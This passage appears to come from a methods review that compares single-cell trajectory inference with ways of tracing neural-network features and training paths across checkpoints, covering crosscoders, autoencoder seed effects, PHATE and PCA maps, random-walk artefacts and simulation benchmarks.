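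The crosscoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into one list of feature strengths, f(x), then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore keeps the same index at every checkpoint. Its direction and its *decoder norm*, the length of its column in W<sub>dec</sub><sup>t</sup>, can change from one checkpoint to the next. If the norm is 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints, the feature seems to have formed mainly between the second and third.

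In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

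Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and turned more slowly afterwards. Stecher and colleagues also found that giving the final network's carriers the directions from step 1,000 raised the loss about as much as removing the carriers. The sharp turn may help explain this, since directions from a network that is still reorganising may be of little use in the finished one.

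In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in models with about a billion weights. They estimated each feature's effect on choosing the right verb form at each checkpoint, then divided it by the feature's total effect across the checkpoints. A feature with effects of 1, 1 and 2 would have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In Pythia, the important features after 1 billion tokens included detectors for the word "woman" and the letters "-ans". By 4 billion tokens there was one for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion there was one for prepositions. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off.

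In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that many features important at 6 billion tokens were specific to one language. By 341 billion tokens, languages in Latin script shared many more important features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. The researchers chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply, and they acknowledge that this choice can influence the results.

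*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study when in training, and at what model size, features for particular concepts appear. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features as a model learns a series of tasks.

He and colleagues fitted their crosscoder to the readout, the matrix that produces the next-word scores. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so each row corresponds to the same token at every checkpoint. The study also shows that the date of emergence depends on what researchers measure. After "The keys to the cabinet", the internal state of a Pythia model at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score than "are" when combined with the readout from that step. The same state gives "are" the higher score when combined with the final readout, so information needed for the right answer was present before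 the model's output showed it.

### Two dictionaries for one network

A feature that fails to match between checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean the network changed, because two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the 160-million-weight Pythia model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds, and only 42% of the features matched. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% matched. Someone who mistook the two Pythia autoencoders for ones trained on successive checkpoints would think that 58% of the features had disappeared and as many new ones had appeared.

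Paulo and Belrose used a different measure of similarity from Stecher and colleagues, so we can't simply subtract their 58% from the later study's births and deaths. But they found that autoencoders agreed more after longer training, and Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion tokens, whereas Stecher and colleagues used at most 256,000 for each. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds, the number of carriers changed by no more than 12%. The count is therefore reproducible, but each repeat could still have picked out different features.

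Seed differences could also help explain why broad features seemed to last longer. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds, and found that the most frequently active features were the most likely to appear in all of them. Such features may be matched across checkpoints partly because autoencoders find them reliably.

Information can remain in a model even when a feature has no match. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that most features recurred either in nearly all the other runs or in almost none. Those that rarely recurred had little individual effect on the model, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. The autoencoders seemed to be using different axes for the same region.

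Very large activations can also make features harder to match between training runs. In the middle layers of many language models, these activations put most of the variation along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that top-k autoencoders rebuild this direction from a different set of features in each run. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features typically had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Stecher and colleagues also used top-k autoencoders, and the smaller Pythia model they studied was one of the five, so their removal experiments need checking for this effect.

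The features a crosscoder learns also depend on its random seed. Delisle and Tan trained several crosscoders on the step-71,000 and final checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, changing only the seed. Only 2.7% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 93% when they handled the dominant direction separately. Across the whole dictionary, about two thirds of the features recurred either way. A crosscoder gives each feature one identity across checkpoints, but a crosscoder trained with another seed may divide the same activations into different features.

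### False births, deaths and matches

Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each at a different stage of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, so the concept may have persisted even though the record, read literally, shows two features disappearing and two new ones appearing. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. The team considers this splitting rare and suggests that the features' firing patterns differ slightly.

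Some crosscoders create false births because their training penalty reduces weak features to zero. Suppose a feature's true strength at a checkpoint is a, and training sets the norm d to minimise (a − d)² + 0.3d. The minimum is at d = a − 0.15, or at zero if a is below 0.15. A feature growing steadily from nothing would therefore seem absent until its strength exceeded 0.15.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found this error when comparing a model before and after chat training. Most of the features that a standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model also had traces in the original. To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues rescaled a feature's direction in one model and tested how well it explained the other model's activations. A version of the top-k rule largely avoided the problem. Bayazit and colleagues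 used the standard penalty, so some of their features may have formed earlier than they seemed to. Their measure of effect can't correct this, because a feature with a norm of zero also has an estimated effect of zero.

The strength of the penalty also affects how many features seem specific to one checkpoint. In one of Delisle and Tan's comparisons of step 71,000 with the final checkpoint, 13.4% of features seemed to exist only at the earlier checkpoint when the penalty was weakest. The figure was at most 0.15% under two stronger penalties and zero under a top-k rule.

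Crosscoders can also make a feature seem older than it is, because f(x) combines activations from early and late checkpoints. Suppose the finished network recognises plural subjects, but an early checkpoint only detects words ending in "s". Plural subjects often end in "s", so the crosscoder can use its plural-subject feature to rebuild some of the early activations. The feature would then have a positive norm at a checkpoint where the network could not yet recognise plural subjects.

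Thresholds make gradual changes look sudden. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as active if it responds to at least 100 of the 20,000 test tokens, so a feature that goes from 99 to 100 appears to switch on. They treat a correlation of 0.51 as survival but one of 0.49 as a death and a birth. Small changes can also add up along a chain of matches. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C, A and C can be almost uncorrelated. Stecher and colleagues checked for this by comparing the carriers' firing at step 1,000 directly with their final firing, and found that the two were already similar.

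The autoencoder itself can fail. In the last layer of the smaller Pythia model, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The activations had become concentrated in a few directions, and the autoencoder reconstructed them so badly that replacing the layer's output with its average harmed the model less than using the reconstruction. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data barely changed the count. The layer did change, but the drop in active features doesn't show that it lost hundreds of abilities.

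### Births between distant checkpoints

Long gaps between checkpoints make births look rarer, because more short-lived features come and go unrecorded. Suppose a network forms one feature per step, and features last 1,000 steps on average, with the same chance of disappearing at every step. A checkpoint saved after a gap of T steps will contain 1,000 × (1 − e<sup>−T/1,000</sup>) of the features formed during the gap:

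| Gap | 1,000 steps | 9,000 steps | 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New features found** | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Apparent births per step** | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

The apparent birth rate falls 25-fold although the true rate never changes. False births from seed differences also make the apparent rate fall as the gap between checkpoints grows. If every comparison produced 500 of them, they would add 0.5 births per step over a gap of 1,000 steps but 0.0125 over a gap of 40,000, a fortyfold difference.

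Stecher and colleagues report that features formed, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than later. The first gap between their checkpoints was 1,000 steps and the longest were 40,000, so the spacing probably explains part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it. They also totalled the number of tokens that new features responded to, which fell from 1.29 million in the first gap to 154,000 in the second, although the second was nine times longer. If features had formed at a constant rate, this total should not have fallen. The slowdown therefore looks real, at least for features that respond to many tokens, but its size is uncertain.

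### Features have no barcodes

The Hungarian algorithm solves a form of optimal transport in which every feature has equal weight and the distance between two features is one minus their correlation. It therefore relies on the same assumption used for cells, that total movement between snapshots is as small as possible. Biologists can check their matches using inherited DNA barcodes, but researchers have no equivalent for learned features.

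Some researchers start each checkpoint's autoencoder from the weights of the previous one, so that features keep their numbers. These numbers label the autoencoder's features, not anything in the network itself, and a feature can keep its number while its meaning changes.

There may be no correct way to match features across checkpoints. Whether one cell descends from another does not depend on the biologist's method. But Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses. If so, two good autoencoders could give different histories of the same training run without either being wrong.

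### Controls for feature histories

The most useful control is to train two or more autoencoders with different seeds at every checkpoint. If 50% of features match across seeds at the same checkpoint and 45% match between checkpoints, most of the unmatched features between checkpoints are not evidence that the network changed. Researchers can also restrict the analysis to features that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from such features, and after brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries did.

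A second comparison would match features between independent training runs, such as the repeated runs of Pythia. Any network trained on English text may learn a feature for plural nouns. If features from independent runs match as often as features from successive checkpoints, a match between checkpoints shows that both networks learned the same thing, but not that one feature persisted.

Researchers can test how much the gaps between checkpoints matter by repeating the analysis with different sets of checkpoints. When Ge and colleagues used 16 checkpoints instead of 32, the overall pattern hardly changed. This supports their general account but doesn't confirm the dates of individual features. Rerunning the training within a gap and saving more checkpoints would test those dates directly.

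Researchers can avoid the matching problem by choosing and defining a concept beforehand. For example, He and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to tell from a model's internal state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. These labels mean the same thing at every checkpoint, so researchers can compare the probe's accuracy over time without matching features. This only works for concepts that someone has thought to test.

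## Can low-dimensional maps of training be trusted?

A network's state may be a list of millions of weights or thousands of outputs, so researchers often summarise training on a flat map, as biologists do with cells. Every flat map distorts something. At most three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, but in a space with a thousand dimensions, a thousand points can be. In single-cell biology, RNA velocity arrows can easily form a clear flow across a misleading map, and maps of training carry similar risks.

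### How PHATE draws a map

PHATE is a mapping method that Moon and colleagues designed for single-cell data. Like diffusion pseudotime, it imagines a random walk between similar cells. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, set out the steps. The program measures the distance E<sub>ij</sub> between every two cells and turns it into an *affinity*,

K<sub>ij</sub> = ½ exp[−(E<sub>ij</sub>/ε<sub>i</sub>)<sup>α</sup>] + ½ exp[−(E<sub>ij</sub>/ε<sub>j</sub>)<sup>α</sup>],

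where ε<sub>i</sub> is the distance from cell i to its kth nearest neighbour, and α sets how quickly affinity falls with distance. If ε is 1 for both cells and α is 2, cells 1 unit apart have an affinity of 0.37 and cells 2 units apart have an affinity of 0.02. Since ε is larger where cells are sparse, isolated cells still have neighbours.

Dividing each row of K by its total gives P, a table of the chances of hopping from one cell to another. Raising P to the power t gives the chances after t hops. The chances for a single hop depend on a few noisy distances, but after many hops, two starting cells have similar chances of landing on any given cell only if many short routes connect them.

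The program then compares cells by their *potential distance*, ‖log P<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> − log P<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup>‖, where P<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> is cell i's row of chances after t hops. The logarithm gives weight to rarely visited places. Chances of 0.50 and 0.41 differ by 0.09, as do chances of 0.10 and 0.01, but the logarithms of the first pair differ by 0.2 and those of the second by 2.3. Distant regions of the data therefore affect each cell's position. *Multidimensional scaling* then arranges the cells on the page so that the distances between them match the potential distances as closely as possible.

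### Linking neurons across epochs

Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, adapted PHATE to training and called their version M-PHATE. Each point is one neuron at one *epoch*, or pass through the training data. They describe the neuron by its activations on a fixed set of inputs, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M-PHATE links neurons with similar activations at the same epoch, and links each neuron to itself at other epochs. No other points are linked, so the random walk can't step directly from one neuron to a different neuron at another epoch.

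The test network had three layers of 64 neurons and was trained for 300 epochs to read the handwritten digits of MNIST. On the map, the points representing its neurons moved far between early epochs and less later on, as the network settled. Late in training, neurons that responded most to the same digit grouped together, and these groups often included neurons from different layers.

The map is much better evidence of when a neuron changed than of which neurons resemble each other. The team checked it by comparing each point's ten nearest neighbours on the map with its ten nearest in the original data. When they compared a neuron with itself at other epochs, 95% of these neighbours matched. When they compared different neurons at the same epoch, only 26% did. That is well above the 5% expected by chance and the 6% that ordinary t-SNE achieved, but most of a neuron's closest neighbours on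 the map are still not its closest neighbours in the data.

Gigante and colleagues also trained networks on five tasks in succession. On the maps, networks that forgot earlier tasks tended to reorganise abruptly when the task changed. Across nine combinations of task type and training method, final loss tended to be lower when groups of neurons survived the change better, with a correlation of about −0.94. But nearly all of this correlation comes from the three combinations with the hardest task type, and there is almost none among the other six.

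In another experiment, the team found that among eight networks, those with more widely spread points on the map overfitted less. The rank correlation between spread and overfitting was −0.98. It was still −0.95 when the team built the maps from training images, although one network's spread fell from 382 to 59. The ranking was therefore more dependable than the size of the spread. Because the team tested only eight networks and trained them differently, the result doesn't show that spread would predict overfitting elsewhere.

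### Maps with a known answer

Xie and colleagues extended M-PHATE to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one time-step at a time. In their version, MM-PHATE, each point is one neuron at one time-step of one epoch. They first tested it on simulated activity where they knew the right answer. In one test, a parameter μ rose from −1 to 2 over the simulated epochs for six neurons and stayed at −1 for four controls. Activity settled to a fixed point when μ was negative and into a loop of radius √μ when it was positive.

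MM-PHATE put the epochs in order and showed the later ones as a single shared loop, whereas principal component analysis and several other methods showed loops that grew. The growth is real, as the radius doubles between μ = 0.5 and μ = 2. Xie and colleagues still count MM-PHATE's map as a success because the growth in the other maps hid the change from a fixed point to a loop. MM-PHATE rescales each neuron's activations before comparing them, so it suits questions about the form of the activity better than questions about its size.

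A second test used two groups of neurons with the same underlying dynamics, but with one group's coordinates smoothly distorted. MM-PHATE put the groups in different places but preserved the general progression in both. Two runs that lie apart on such a map may therefore differ only in how they represent the same process.

The team then mapped a network that learned to classify a monkey's reaching movements from brain recordings. Between epochs 30 and 50, the neurons' points drew closer together at early time-steps and spread out at later ones. Around the same epochs, classifiers trained directly on the network's internal states began to identify the movement's direction more accurately from later time-steps than from earlier ones. This result supports the map better than a second map would, because the classifiers didn't use the map's coordinates.

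### Three dimensions for 151,407 networks

Mao and colleagues, whose progress coordinate appeared earlier as a clock, also mapped the predictions of image classifiers. They saved about 70 checkpoints from each of their 2,296 CIFAR-10 set-ups, for a total of 151,407 networks. They measured the distance between two networks' predictions as

d<sub>B</sub> = −(1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> log Σ<sub>c</sub> √(p<sub>n,c</sub> q<sub>n,c</sub>),

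where p<sub>n,c</sub> and q<sub>n,c</sub> are the probabilities that the two networks give to label c for image n. They then used *InPCA*, a relative of principal component analysis that reproduces every such distance exactly if one keeps all its dimensions. They preferred it to t-SNE and UMAP, which roughly preserve short distances but distort the overall geometry.

Distances on an InPCA map can still mislead, because some axes subtract from the squared distance. If two points differ by 3 on an ordinary axis and by 3 on a subtracting one, they look about 4.2 units apart on the page, but their true distance is 9 − 9 = 0. The second axis of the CIFAR-10 map is a subtracting one, and some well-trained networks look more than 4 units from the correct answers, although d<sub>B</sub> is less than 0.2.

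Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure. If Λ<sub>k</sub> measures the contribution of dimension k, the score for the first d dimensions is

1 − √(Σ<sub>k>d</sub> Λ<sub>k</sub>² / Σ<sub>k</sub> Λ<sub>k</sub>²).

A map can capture most of the variance and still have the wrong shape. Ordinary principal component analysis captured 91% of the variance in three dimensions but gave a worse picture. In its map, the shortest path from ignorance to truth ran close to some of the training paths, although in the full space that path was far from all of them.

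To find out what makes training paths differ, the team compared whole runs at equal progress. Architecture mattered most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Runs that differed only in their starting weights followed very similar paths. These conclusions don't depend on the map, because the comparison used all the predictions. The team drew the smooth curves on the published maps by hand to guide the reader, so those curves should be read with caution.

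### Principal components of a model's outputs

*Essential dynamics* applies principal component analysis to a record of a system's states over time. Amadei and colleagues introduced it in molecular biology in 1993. For a neural network, researchers collect the network's outputs on the same inputs at every checkpoint and put them in a table with one row per checkpoint. The first principal component is the direction in which the rows vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. Plotting each checkpoint's position along these two directions shows the training run as a curve.

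In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this method on many runs at once. Their models saw examples of a linear rule and predicted the next value. Each run drew its rules either from a fixed set of between 1 and 32,768 or from an unlimited supply. At each checkpoint, they recorded 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences, or 8,192 numbers. With an intermediate number of rules, a run's path first bent towards *ridge regression*, a general method that also works on new rules, and then turned towards the best solution for the memorised set of rules.

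The two plotted dimensions accounted for only 27.5% of the variance, so the bend alone was not enough evidence. The team added the two known solutions to the map after calculating the components, so the solutions couldn't influence the axes. They also measured each network's distance from both solutions using all its predictions, and tested the models on new rules. In models trained on an intermediate number of rules, error on new rules fell and then rose again, as expected if the models learned the general method and later stopped using it.

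### The curve that a random walk makes

A random walk can also appear as a smooth curve on such a map. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed walks in which every step is random and independent of the others. They proved that, for a long walk in very many dimensions, the kth principal component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7%, or 83% in total, although the walk has no preferred direction.

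The reason is that random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the positions at steps s and t is therefore nearly proportional to |t − s|. Every long random walk has almost the same table of distances, so every one gives almost the same map. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k:

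| Share of the walk completed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First component** | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| **Second component** | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These form a parabola when plotted against each other, with its turn at the halfway point. A researcher could easily mistake the turn for the start of a new phase of training, although nothing happened at that point.

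Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this result with the weights of a ResNet-50 image classifier. On maps of 1,500 consecutive steps from the middle of training, the path of the weights strongly resembled a random walk. The main difference was that the first component of the network's path contained more of the variance, which suggests that the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. A smooth curve with a few dominant dimensions is therefore weak evidence of orderly development, although the resemblance doesn't mean that the network was learning nothing.

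The result also implies that a single long random walk would score about 92% in three dimensions by Mao and colleagues' formula, higher than the 76% they found. Their finding is still remarkable because it covers thousands of runs, and independent random walks wouldn't share the same three dimensions. When the team analyzed weights instead of predictions, the share in the top few dimensions did fall in proportion to the number of different starting points, as it would for independent walks.

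Training runs share dimensions partly because successful runs usually go from ignorance to truth and learn the same easy images first. An InPCA map built from only four reference points (ignorance, truth and averages from early and late in training) preserved the distances between networks about as well as the original map. Training on random labels also gave a low-dimensional map, so a low-dimensional map doesn't show that a network has found a real pattern in the labels.

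A random walk explains some turns poorly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* mapped models by their losses on individual tokens and found that their paths turned while induction heads were forming. The path of a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, had no such turn. A random walk would have produced a turn in every model's path.

### Could the map be an elephant?

UMAP and t-SNE don't use fixed directions, so the parabola is less of a concern, but the distances on their maps are hard to interpret. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, made this point with Picasso, a program that forces cells into any flat shape the user chooses. They arranged real cells in the outline of an elephant or a flower, and preserved the distances within and between cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are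 arbitrary.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that the comparison used the wrong measures. They accepted that UMAP and t-SNE don't preserve distances, but the methods are meant to keep neighbours and cell types together. Measures of those properties do distinguish them from the elephant. The two positions are compatible in practice. A biologist can use such a map to look for groups of similar cells, but shouldn't treat the gap between two groups as a measure of how much they differ.

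In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) took the warning into account when they applied UMAP to a language model with 3 million weights. Each point on their maps is a token in its context, described by 16 measurements, one for each of the model's attention heads. Each measurement is of how the loss on that token varies with the overall loss when the researchers slightly disturb that head. At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape that the team calls a serpent. Tokens that repeat an earlier sequence separate from the rest while the induction mechanism forms. Spaces and line breaks form a "fin", which the team links to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting them.

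The serpent is long because most of the variation in the data lay along one line. A single principal component contained 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. Wang and colleagues relied only on large-scale patterns that depend on which points are neighbours. They also averaged the original measurements for each kind of token, and found similar maps for four models with different seeds. The separation of token types is therefore more trustworthy than the serpent's exact shape.

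### Continuity by construction

M-PHATE can make neurons seem to persist because its graph links each neuron to itself across epochs. Suppose a network has 192 neurons, and each neuron takes on an independent random pattern of activations at each of 300 epochs. With enough inputs, all the patterns are about equally far apart, so every permitted link has an affinity of about 0.37. Each point, which represents one neuron at one epoch, has 299 links to the same neuron at other epochs, 191 to other neurons at the same epoch, and none to other neurons at other epochs. The random walk would therefore move to the same neuron at another epoch about 61% of the time, and the map would tend to group each neuron's points together even though its activations at different epochs were unrelated.

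The links have a real basis, because a neuron keeps its place in the network. But they put the neuron's identity into the map beforehand, so the map can't be evidence that the neuron's function persisted. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method builds in continuity, and that abrupt restarts or extreme learning rates may make its maps harder to interpret.

### Checks for a map of training

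A map of a random walk shows how much structure the method produces by itself. The simulated walk should match the real run in number of checkpoints, spacing and step sizes, because all of these can affect where the curve turns. To link a turn to a particular ability, researchers can also map a model that can't acquire that ability, like the one-layer model.

Shuffling the checkpoints' time labels is a weak test because neither principal component analysis nor M-PHATE uses the checkpoints' order. Every point would stay where it was, and only the line joining them would change. A better test is to start from the first checkpoint and add the changes between successive checkpoints in a random order. The new path has the same start, end and step sizes, but its events happen at different times. If it turns in the same way, the original turn is not evidence of an event. For M-PHATE, researchers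 can instead shuffle the neurons' numbers separately at each epoch. If points with the same number still gather together, the links M-PHATE adds between them are at least partly responsible.

When two runs seem to meet or separate on a map, researchers should check the distance between them in the full space, and they need to know what distance counts as small. In Mao and colleagues' study, networks at equal progress that differed only in their starting weights were typically about 0.05 from their average prediction. A gap between two architectures no larger than this would mean little, however wide it looked on the map.

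Trying several mapping methods helps if they make different assumptions. PHATE, UMAP and t-SNE all start from each point's neighbours, so a poor choice of neighbours can distort all three maps. Principal component analysis doesn't use neighbours, but it can make a random walk look like a parabola. A pattern that appears with both kinds of method, and in runs with different seeds, is less likely to be an artefact of the map.

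## How are inferred trajectories tested against a known truth?

Methods that agree on a trajectory may still share a mistake, so a direct test needs data with a known answer. For cells, inherited barcodes provide part of that answer, and simulations provide all of it. For networks, researchers can choose tasks simple enough to let them calculate the course of training or identify exactly what the network learned.

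### Simulated cells

*Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells* (Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that starts from groups of genes that switch one another on and off. If each group activates the next, the simulated cells develop along a line. If the last group also represses the first, the cells go round a cycle. If two groups repress each other, the path forks.

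Dyngen then simulates individual events in each cell, such as making, splicing or breaking down one RNA molecule. For example, if a cell has 20 RNA molecules and each has a 10% chance of breaking down within an hour, the cell loses about two in that hour, at random moments. Finally, dyngen imitates sequencing, using a real dataset as a model. The user gets a table of counts like one from an experiment, along with each cell's true position in the process and the true rate of every reaction.

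Other simulators describe cells more simply. SERGIO also starts from a gene network but uses differential equations with added noise. BoolODE starts from yes-or-no rules, such as "gene C is on if A is on and B is off", and converts them into equations. Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues (2020) used cells simulated this way to test programs that infer gene networks. PROSSTT first gives each cell a pseudotime, then calculates the cell's gene expression from it.

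### When the simulator and the method share an assumption

PROSSTT simulates data in which expression changes smoothly with pseudotime, which is what pseudotime methods assume. A high score on this data shows that a method can cope with noise, but not that it would work on a tissue where expression doesn't change smoothly.

Dyngen is a harder test for pseudotime, but in one respect it is an easy test for RNA velocity. Genes in dyngen affect each other's production rates, but their splicing and degradation rates per molecule stay constant, as most velocity methods assume. Tests on dyngen's data therefore can't reveal the reversed arrows that changes in splicing or degradation rates can cause.

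Cannoodt and colleagues ran velocyto and scVelo on 42 simulated datasets and compared each gene's estimated velocity with the true one. Three quarters of the correlations were below 0.16. The arrows were much more accurate, and three quarters scored above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means exactly the right direction. This supports the earlier evidence from dividing cells that correct arrows can come from inaccurate velocities. The poor velocity result is also more convincing than a good one would have been, because the simulator favoured the methods.

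Dyngen simulates each cell independently, so it can't be used to test how well a method works when cells exchange signals. Researchers have to violate assumptions one at a time to find out which ones matter, as Weinreb and colleagues did when they added oscillations to their simulations.

### Forty-five methods on 339 datasets

Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues (2019) ran the largest comparison of pseudotime methods, testing 45 of them on 110 real and 229 simulated datasets in *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*. They measured each method's accuracy, how well it handled large datasets, how much its results changed when they left out 5% of the cells and genes, and how easy it was to use.

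Saelens and colleagues used four measures of accuracy. These compared the inferred and true trajectories by their shape, the assignment of cells to branches, the positions of cells along them, and the genes that changed along them. The choice of measures was not obvious, and in an article about the project, they report replacing three of the four between the first draft and the final version.

No method was best on every dataset. The single most reliable method gave a top result, meaning one that scored at least 95% as well as the best method on that dataset, on about 27% of datasets. When six more methods were also run, at least one of the seven gave a top result on 74% of datasets, although the user would still have to work out which result to believe. Slingshot tended to do better on simple shapes, while methods such as PAGA did better on trees and more complex shapes. The team therefore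 recommends choosing a method mainly by the size of the dataset and the expected shape of the trajectory, and confirming the result with other methods.

The benchmark was lenient in some ways. If a program needed a starting cell, the team took one from the true trajectory, so the benchmark didn't test whether a user could find the root. The measure of cell positions also ignores direction, because it compares the distances between pairs of cells. In the earlier five-cell example, the orders A–B–C–D–E and E–D–C–B–A would get the same score.

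For real data, the truth was often coarse or uncertain. "Gold standard" datasets grouped cells using information from outside the expression data, such as cell sorting, but usually gave only the order of the groups, not of the cells within them. "Silver standard" datasets took their reference trajectories from the expression data. *scShaper*, which introduces another pseudotime method, notes that the original researchers had inferred the silver-standard pseudotimes with trajectory programs. A new program can therefore score well by making the same mistakes as those programs. Still, scores on the silver-standard and simulated data correlated with scores on the gold-standard data at 0.5 to 0.9, so they were informative.

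All the datasets came from dynamic processes, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often a method infers a trajectory where none exists. The four unconnected clusters that Fang and colleagues simulated show why benchmarks also need datasets without a trajectory.

Many later comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and they reuse these tools. *A robust and accurate single-cell data trajectory inference method using ensemble pseudotime* compares its method with eight others on 26 of the gold-standard datasets. *FIERCE*, which introduces a method based on cells' potential to develop, uses ten dyngen datasets, each with 5,000 cells and one fork. Its method ranked first, followed by Monocle 3, Slingshot and RNA velocity. These results are weaker evidence than an independent benchmark, because developers can adjust their own method until it does well on the chosen test. The *FIERCE*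 ranking also provides little evidence of how the methods perform on cycles or larger trees, since every dataset has a single fork.

### Predicting a missing time point

With a real time course, researchers can hide one sample, fit a method to the others, and compare its prediction with the hidden sample. *TrajectoryNet* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used this test on its own program for learning continuous flows. It measured error by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the predicted cells would have to move to match the real ones.

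One dataset came from the developing mouse cortex and had four time points. The other had five and came from embryoid bodies, clumps of human stem cells that develop into several cell types. The team also tested versions of TrajectoryNet with extra terms, one to keep paths near measured cells and one to make them follow RNA velocity. Lower scores are better:

| Prediction | Mouse cortex | Embryoid bodies |
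|---|---|---|
| **Basic TrajectoryNet** | 0.897 | 0.813 |
| **Kept near measured cells** | 0.888 | 0.784 |
| **Kept near cells and following RNA velocity** | 0.859 | 0.848 |
| **Optimal transport in straight lines** | 1.096 | 0.821 |
| **Copy of the previous sample** | 1.600 | 1.309 |

TrajectoryNet clearly beat straight-line transport on the cortex, but the two were close on the embryoid bodies. Some time points were also easier to predict than the averages suggest. At the last hidden time point in the embryoid bodies, the best version of TrajectoryNet scored 0.810, only slightly better than the 0.814 from copying the previous sample, which assumes that nothing changed.

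A hidden sample can expose some wrong couplings. If the two crossing cells in the earlier example changed at a steady rate, both were at 1.5 halfway through. Optimal transport's wrong pairing puts them at 0.5 and 2.5, which doesn't match a sample hidden at that point. But adding the halfway sample to the data wouldn't determine the true pairing, because the two cells look identical there.

### Correct snapshots and wrong paths

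Passing the test doesn't show that the paths are right. Tong and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated points spread evenly around a circle and moving anticlockwise. The distribution never changes, but because this was a simulation, the team could also compare the predicted position of each point with its true position:

| Prediction | Error in the distribution | Error in the paths |
|---|---|---|
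| **Optimal transport** | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| **Copy of the previous sample** | 0.035 | 0.192 |
| **Basic TrajectoryNet** | 0.037 | 0.190 |
| **TrajectoryNet given the velocities** | 0.033 | 0.068 |

Optimal transport had the smallest error in the distribution but the same path error as predicting no movement. Only the version with velocity information predicted the paths well, and its distribution score was no better than optimal transport's. On two other simulated datasets, where points moved along an arch or a branching tree, versions that predicted the distribution better also predicted the paths better. The test is therefore most useful when wrong paths would carry cells through places where the hidden sample has no cells.

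Nguyen and Malysheva sharpened this test by building a known circulation into simulated data. They measured the error in the estimated circulation as a percentage of the true circulation's size, so an estimate of zero circulation has an error of 100%. A flow without circulation matched every snapshot exactly but still had an error of 100%, even with unlimited data.

They then tried their own method, which fits one fixed drift to all the snapshots. In a system with twelve variables and five snapshots of 40,000 cells each, its average error was about 0.75 over twelve simulations. A method given the exact form of the equations reached 0.31. These are modest results for simulated data with no sequencing errors and a known noise level.

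The timing of the snapshots mattered more than the details of the method. When the team shortened the span of the five snapshots from 1.45 time units to 0.20, the error rose from 0.78 to about 31, much larger than the error from reporting no circulation. The cloud had too little time to change shape, and circulation under a fixed rule is detectable only through such changes. Frequent sampling makes optimal transport's least-movement assumption safer, but taking the same number of samples over a shorter period can hide circulation.

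Choosing a method's settings by its fit to snapshots can make the inferred dynamics less accurate. In one of Nguyen and Malysheva's simulations, the fit kept improving during training after the error in the circulation had begun to grow.

### Simulated cells that appear more than once

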